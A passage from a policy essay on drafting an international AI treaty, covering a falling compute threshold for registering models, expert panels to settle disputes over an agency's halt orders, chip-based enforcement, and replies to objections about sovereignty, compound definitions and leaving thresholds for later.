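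The compute threshold for registration could also fall automatically, for example by half each year, unless members voted to keep it. If the conference deadlocked, registrations would then increase instead of the rule becoming obsolete. After three years the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^24 operations, which 100 chips could reach in a year. Members would eventually want to stop the fall, and having to vote would at least make them review the threshold.

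Disputes over a halt should be narrow and settled quickly. The treaty could let a government challenge a halt only on the grounds that the Agency did not follow its procedure or that another team gets a different result from the same test. A panel of three experts, none from the developer's country, would rerun the test and decide within 30 days, and the halt would stay in force until then. Complaints that the threshold is wrong, or that the model is too useful to stop, would go to the members as proposals to change the Annex.

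A government might still ignore the panel. The Agency could not force it to comply, but other members could respond together. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let only members have AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Threatening to cut off chips would put pressure on most countries, but much less on one that makes its own.

### Objections

Governments are willing to act at home before any harm occurs, but they resist giving foreigners that power. The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June without waiting for a disaster, and all three of the main proposals in Congress would let it block dangerous models. Many diplomats would say that states will never let an international body act that early, and they have good evidence, since not even the IAEA can close anything on its own authority.

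One answer is to let the Agency make the finding and oblige the member state to order the halt. Article 5 would begin "A member state shall halt", and the Agency would report any state that failed to. This is weaker, because the government with the most to lose would control the halt. But states are much more likely to sign it, and every other member would know which threshold the model had met. The US government might even come to support it, since it would put inspectors into Chinese laboratories. I think the objection is probably right about an international power to halt a model today, but much less persuasive about registration, incident reports and inspections. The treaty could bring those into force first and leave the halt to a later protocol.

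A second objection, which is partly true, is that a combined definition inherits the weaknesses of all its parts. If registration covers 90 per cent of dangerous models and testing catches 90 per cent of those, the Agency finds only 81 per cent of dangerous models. Adding other ways onto the register helps. If incidents and the Agency's own tests bring in half of the models that the compute threshold misses, registration covers 95 per cent and the Agency finds about 86 per cent.

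Combining the measures can weaken a definition, depending on how the drafter connects them. If a treaty required a death toll, a high risk estimate and a dangerous ability before a halt, a developer could avoid the halt by successfully disputing any one of them. Under the articles above, a bad risk estimate can put a threshold in the wrong place, but the Agency can move it after the next near miss. A dispute over a death toll does not affect the Agency's powers. However, the definition is longer than a single number, and each article adds another possible legal dispute.

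The last objection is that details can wait until states agree on the aim. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a respectable precedent, since it left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the treaty came into force in 1970, and AI has no such agency. The climate treaty is a more worrying precedent, because in 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They did not formally adopt a limit of 2°C until 2010. An 18-year delay in settling the details for AI would span many generations of models.

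The treaty can leave the exact thresholds for later, as long as it settles who will choose them, by what vote and by what date. It should also include provisional thresholds that apply until members agree on better ones. A government that dislikes the provisional thresholds would then have to negotiate replacements, whereas with an empty annex it could avoid thresholds simply by not negotiating.
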